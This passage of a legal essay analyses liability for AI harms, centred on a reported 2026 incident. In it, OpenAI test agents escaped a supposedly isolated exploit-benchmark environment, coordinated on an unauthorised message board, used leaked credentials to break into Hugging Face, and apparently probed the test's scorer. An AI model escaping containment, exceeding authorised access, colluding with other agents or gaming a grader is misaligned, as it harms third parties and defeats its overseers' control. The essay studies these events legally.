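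A fixed threshold also catches more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, they expected it to catch about 15 new models a year. A small office could more realistically handle that number, but a model would then drop out of the rules once others had grown large enough, even if it was no safer than before.

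Supporters reply that computation is only a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a trigger that picks out models for closer examination through reports and tests. A company can estimate the computation before training begins, when there is no model to test. This is a good reply for models trained from scratch, because a very large run usually produces a capable model, but it is much weaker for fine-tuning.

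In the example, SB 53 applies to neither company, while the AI Act treats L as the provider of M and F as the provider of the app. The user's injury may be a "serious incident" that L would have to report to the AI Office, but F has no duty under the model rules to tell L about it. If L or F had broken a mandatory safety rule, the user might be able to use the breach in a product liability claim.

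## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: harm from a model not supplied to anyone

Most rules on the sale, export or safety of AI models start to apply when a developer supplies something to others. In July 2026, AI agents (models that can use software tools and work through long tasks) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI had not sold, licensed or published the model that did most of the damage.

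### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. The agents got out, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and broke into the company's servers between 11 and 13 July. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying more to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked than to steal the answers. The agents took credentials, limited private data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not affect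 OpenAI customers' data.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so some of the figures are approximate.

The attack involved two models. OpenAI attributes most of it to a research model that it never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but the copies involved ran without the usual filters and with reduced safeguards. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a joint letter from 15 states, describes the research model as one that OpenAI "released",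 which is wrong if it means that outsiders could use the model.

### Rules that need a transfer

Export officials had no shipment to license, because the models stayed on OpenAI's computers while the agents sent commands over the network. Customs officers had no import to charge duty on. The break-in was not a service either, since Hugging Face had not asked OpenAI's agents to do anything.

In an American product liability case, Hugging Face might point out that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but customers use a version with different safeguards. OpenAI later found that its ChatGPT settings could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. The AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products, also appears to assume that a developer has supplied something.

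The EU's new product rules go slightly further, because they also cover a product that a company first uses commercially in the EU without marketing it. A laboratory that ran an unreleased model in a European data centre might therefore be liable if the model injured somebody. Hugging Face could not claim under these rules, because they compensate only individuals.

### Computer-intrusion law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calls the law on AI hacking unclear but stresses that the offender must "knowingly" hack. He is not a lawyer, but the statute's wording supports him.

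In *United States v Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student who had released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many computers. He had not meant to cause the damage, but it was enough that he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI's position is better because it meant its agents to stay inside the test environment.

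One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". A prosecutor could not easily use this to show intent, because courts treat a program as a tool and look for intent in the people who run it. The case would be stronger if employees had known about the attack and let it continue. Staff had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet in late May, and on 27 June the on-call team linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym but advised that nobody was required to stop the test. Neither incident involved the attack on Hugging Face, which began two weeks after the second.

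The same Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not use it to argue that OpenAI had trained its model carelessly.

### Negligence

An ordinary negligence claim requires neither a sale nor an intention to break in. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

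OpenAI's own account provides good evidence of a breach. The company had tools that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The design of the test also contributed. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks:

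198 ÷ 898 ≈ 0.22

These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. METR found that many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI could have removed such tasks or trained its agents to give up on them, and either step would have been a small burden compared with the damage.

OpenAI can argue that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents combined flaws nobody knew about. It also says that the managers who handled an earlier breach of its systems, on 5 July, did not know about the message board. That defence is weaker, because a company usually cannot excuse itself by showing that one team failed to inform another.

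OpenAI tightened its controls after the attack, but California's rules of evidence do not let a claimant use later precautions to prove earlier carelessness. The rule, which encourages companies to fix problems quickly, doesn't protect OpenAI's statements about what its staff noticed in May and June.

Loss may be the hardest element to prove. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove customers away, because the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that its case is different because the agents interfered with its servers and data. A customer who only lost a day's work while Hugging Face changed its passwords would probably recover nothing from OpenAI.

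Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences and for details of the hack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI could agree to this without anyone having to prove fault.

### Whether testing is a dangerous activity

Some people would hold a laboratory liable for whatever its agents do, however careful it was. Courts already do this for a few unusually dangerous activities. In *Luthringer v Moore* (1948), a pest exterminator released poison gas in a basement, and it leaked into a neighbouring pharmacy and injured a man who worked there. The California Supreme Court held the exterminator strictly liable. A laboratory likewise chooses to run the test, benefits from it and controls the containment, while everyone else on the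 internet is exposed to the agent and can do little to protect themselves.

Opponents argue that a developer should pay only if it could foresee the harm and owed the victim a recognised duty. Courts have traditionally limited such duties because a single mistake could otherwise make a company liable to an almost unlimited number of strangers. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to learn what safeguards a model needs before release, and has to switch some safeguards off to measure what the model can do. Liability for every accident might lead companies to test or disclose less. METR's staff were aware that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators.

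Strict liability also fits the facts poorly. It generally covers activities that stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, but OpenAI's own analysis suggests that ordinary monitoring would have caught the problem. Stronger evidence of carelessness therefore weakens the case for strict liability. American courts also mostly reserve the rule for physical harm. It might make more sense for a future model that no known method could contain, but the case for banning tests of such a model would be at least as strong.

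### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that AI companies, like any business, must develop their models safely, transparently, responsibly and lawfully, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from their experiments. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details.

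A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something a whole community shares, such as clean air or a usable road. A California appeals court applied the idea to a product in *People v ConAgra* (2017), upholding the liability of paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled the pills after selling them. OpenAI cannot easily make that argument because it still had the model. Testing the model looks more like running a factory that leaks fumes than like selling a bad product.

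The judge would still have to decide whether there is a nuisance left to stop. OpenAI has locked away the research model's weights, stopped the tests and tightened its controls. Bonta would answer that the 80 incidents show a continuing practice and that OpenAI is developing much stronger models. The judge would also have to decide whether a danger to computers in general affects the public as nuisance law requires, when the agents broke into only some companies' systems. Private claimants would have an even harder case. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that anyone can sue over a danger from AI before it causes harm.

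The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring. This claim depends on what OpenAI told people, so it does not matter that none of them could use the research model. The law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the judge counted each admitted incident once, the maximum would be small:

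80 × $2,500 = $200,000

If the judge instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be very large. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it operates (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court order about testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the smaller penalty.

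OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He cited the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and promised the company would keep cooperating with Bonta's office.

Neither law requires the judge to decide whether the model is a "dangerous product", as Bonta has called it. By contrast, Florida's suit of June 2026 over ChatGPT includes claims for negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida could plead strict liability more easily because OpenAI supplies ChatGPT to the public. Other states have relied on consumer law to investigate the attack. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law, and the 15 states in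 the Pennsylvania announcement suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

### Incidents at other laboratories

In September 2026, 25 attorneys general from both parties, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate the developers of large AI models. According to the California Attorney General, they were responding partly to reports of critical cyber safety incidents at several leading laboratories. They asked for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing, and for government investigators with direct access to companies' records after an incident. They also asked Congress to let states keep and enforce stricter laws.

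The reports of incidents elsewhere support OpenAI's claim that the problem is common, but being common is only a partial defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. The reports also make later accidents easier to foresee, so a laboratory that let its agents escape in 2027 could hardly argue that nobody had expected it.

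### Safety laws and the Senate proposals

SB 53 is the obvious law for such cases because it requires large developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally. Bonta cited it in September as one of the state's tools, but the complaint's title mentions only the nuisance and unfair competition laws. The EU AI Act excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials rather than a test that escaped.

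At the Senate hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties wanted criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Under Senator Hawley's bill, reckless design would be enough for liability, so a claimant would not have to prove that a company meant its agents to break in. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so the warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would matter more than the monitoring the company could have used.

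If Lab L's model M had broken into Firm F's servers during L's tests, before L published M, F would be in much the same position as Hugging Face. F would probably have to prove that L was careless and that the break-in had damaged F's property. The rules on products and suppliers apply to the injured user in Germany, because M reached that user through a published file and an app.
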